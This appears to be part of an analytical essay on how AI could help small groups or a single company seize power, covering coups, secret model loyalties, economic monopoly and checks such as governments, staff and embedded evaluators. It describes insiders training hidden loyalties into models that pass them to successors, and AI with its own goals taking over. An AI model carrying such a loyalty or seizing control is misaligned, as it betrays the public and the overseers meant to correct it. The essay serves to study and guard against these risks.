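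Such refusals have defeated coups. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and put Wolfgang Kapp in charge of the government. Civil servants would not carry out his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up after four days. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

If AI systems and robots could do these people's jobs, a leader could replace anyone who might refuse. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or informing on the others. The plot then has about an 8% chance that nobody refuses or informs. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, that chance rises to about 77%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real plotters choose people they trust, but a plot that needs fewer helpers is still less likely to fail because one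 of them refuses or informs.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group:

| Method | How it works | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A leader replaces staff or soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader | Courts, legislators and the public can see it happening |
| Secret loyalty | Somebody trains an AI to serve them while it appears to work for others | Testers may discover it, or the customer may use several developers' systems |
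| Exclusive access | A few people use AI far better than anyone else's to plan, hack or design weapons | Rivals may catch up, or colleagues may notice what the computers are doing |

Secret loyalty is especially relevant to an AI company because it has no army of its own. An insider would alter a model's training so that the model served the insider. That model would help build its successors and pass the loyalty on to them. Government departments and armed forces would buy the successors because they performed well, and at some point the systems would act together, so the insider would not need the support of any general. Slow adoption by governments would protect against this, because nobody can take over an army this way until the army depends on AI.

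Proposed safeguards would restore some of the obstacles to seizing power. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, search models for hidden loyalties, and prevent any one person from using the most powerful systems without oversight. Governments could buy from several developers so that no single insider could control all their AI systems. But the people best placed to evade these rules may be the ones who run the company. If they control training, they could order a model that never refuses them, unless their staff or someone outside found out.

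Plotters would also have to trust their AI. Once it had replaced the people who might refuse orders, few people would be left to check whether it was doing what it was told. If it had goals of its own, the plotters would be giving it the access it needed to take over for itself. They might not learn whether it was loyal until after it had seized power.

### One company against the world economy

In an appendix to the essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson asks whether a company could do the same. He thinks it is unlikely but "strikingly plausible". His scenario has two stages.

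First, the company would get a monopoly on advanced AI. It might automate its research before its rivals do and use the resulting burst of progress to pull ahead. Impressive demonstrations would attract investment, which it would use to buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favorable regulation or sabotage its rivals' projects with cyberattacks. If the monopoly held, the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive work, adjusted for quality.

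That still wouldn't be enough, because an economy needs factories, machines and vehicles as well as thinking. The second stage is a race to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before another company catches up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so the company couldn't simply buy it, even if it spent $1 trillion a year. It would have to build machines that build more machines. Forethought gives an example in which the company has $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before it loses its monopoly. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

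$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than the rest of the world has. But at the yearly doubling that Davidson expects at first, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months, less than half of one percent of the world's total, and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. He later added that he had become more optimistic about faster doubling, because the company would probably start the race with AI well beyond the human level.

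Getting the first $1 trillion of machines would also be difficult. Anthropic's record-breaking share offering raised about a twelfth of that. And the company would have to do all this openly, because nobody can hide factories worth hundreds of trillions of dollars.

A company has one advantage over a country. Davidson expects a country's businesses to sell its technology abroad for profit, whereas a single company could more easily refuse any sale that helped its competitors. This is plausible for a company run by a few people with the same aim. It fits Xerox less well, because two of its divisions had trouble agreeing on a printing standard. A company staffed by obedient AI systems might have fewer such disputes.

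### States, rivals and staff

Data centers and factories stand on some country's land and use huge amounts of electricity, so a government with police and soldiers can shut them down. A company that became a military threat would give its government a very strong reason to do so, as Davidson acknowledges. The American government may already have shown how fast it can act. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that in June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

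Taking a model off the market, though, wouldn't stop the company from using it internally. To stop an internal project, officials would have to know about it. They might also hesitate if the government relied on the company for computer security or administration, and Davidson expects an ambitious company to encourage that reliance. A head of state might even prefer to join the plot, in which case the state's control of land and force would add to the danger.

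Competition is another check. If Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the leader has very little time to turn its advantage into anything permanent. But this check weakens if they all agree to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's call for pacing within a day, according to Parekh. A common speed limit would give governments more time to react, but it could also preserve the companies' existing order. Karpf asks who should set the pace and argues against giving so much power to Amodei, whose company was ahead at the time.

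AI companies' employees have so far been hard to keep quiet. In July, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They explained that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. The internal debates that Mills reported in November became public because so many people talked. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, addressed more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A company with this many employees talking to reporters would struggle to hide a plot that required most of its staff.

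However, staff sometimes side with their leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of the employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within a week. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its staff. If AI could do their work, employees could no longer force a board to take a leader back, or stop a leader by walking out.

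### Anthropic's checks on itself

Anthropic has tried to build some restraint into its ownership. Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to defeat all other shareholders combined.

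The founders' control protects Anthropic from investors who want it to sell a dangerous model. Seagate's managers had to please their investors, but Anthropic's founders can disappoint theirs, for good reasons or bad, and stay in charge. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they can do that without losing voting control, so the pledge reduces their wealth without reducing their power. Their control ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

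That leaves the trust as the main internal check on the founders. The directors it elects could, in principle, replace the chief executive. But an amendment can change the trust's powers, and the directors would need to discover a problem early enough to act. OpenAI's experience suggests they would also need support from the people, or the AI systems, that run the company.

Embedded evaluators could help outsiders discover a company's attempt to take control. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Such access could expose a secret project or an unexplained use of computers. But six people can't follow everything that thousands of AI copies do, and the data used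 to train a hidden loyalty into a model might look ordinary. METR also can't stop what it finds, whereas bank examiners are effective partly because the regulators who employ them can penalize or close a bank.

Amodei wants the law to enforce some of these restraints. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. Under the proposal, governments could block the training or use of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Until such a law passes, most of these restraints depend on promises the company could withdraw.

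He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but argues that liability isn't enough, because the incentives are misaligned. Liability is especially weak against a seizure of power, since people who expect to control the courts have little reason to fear damages.
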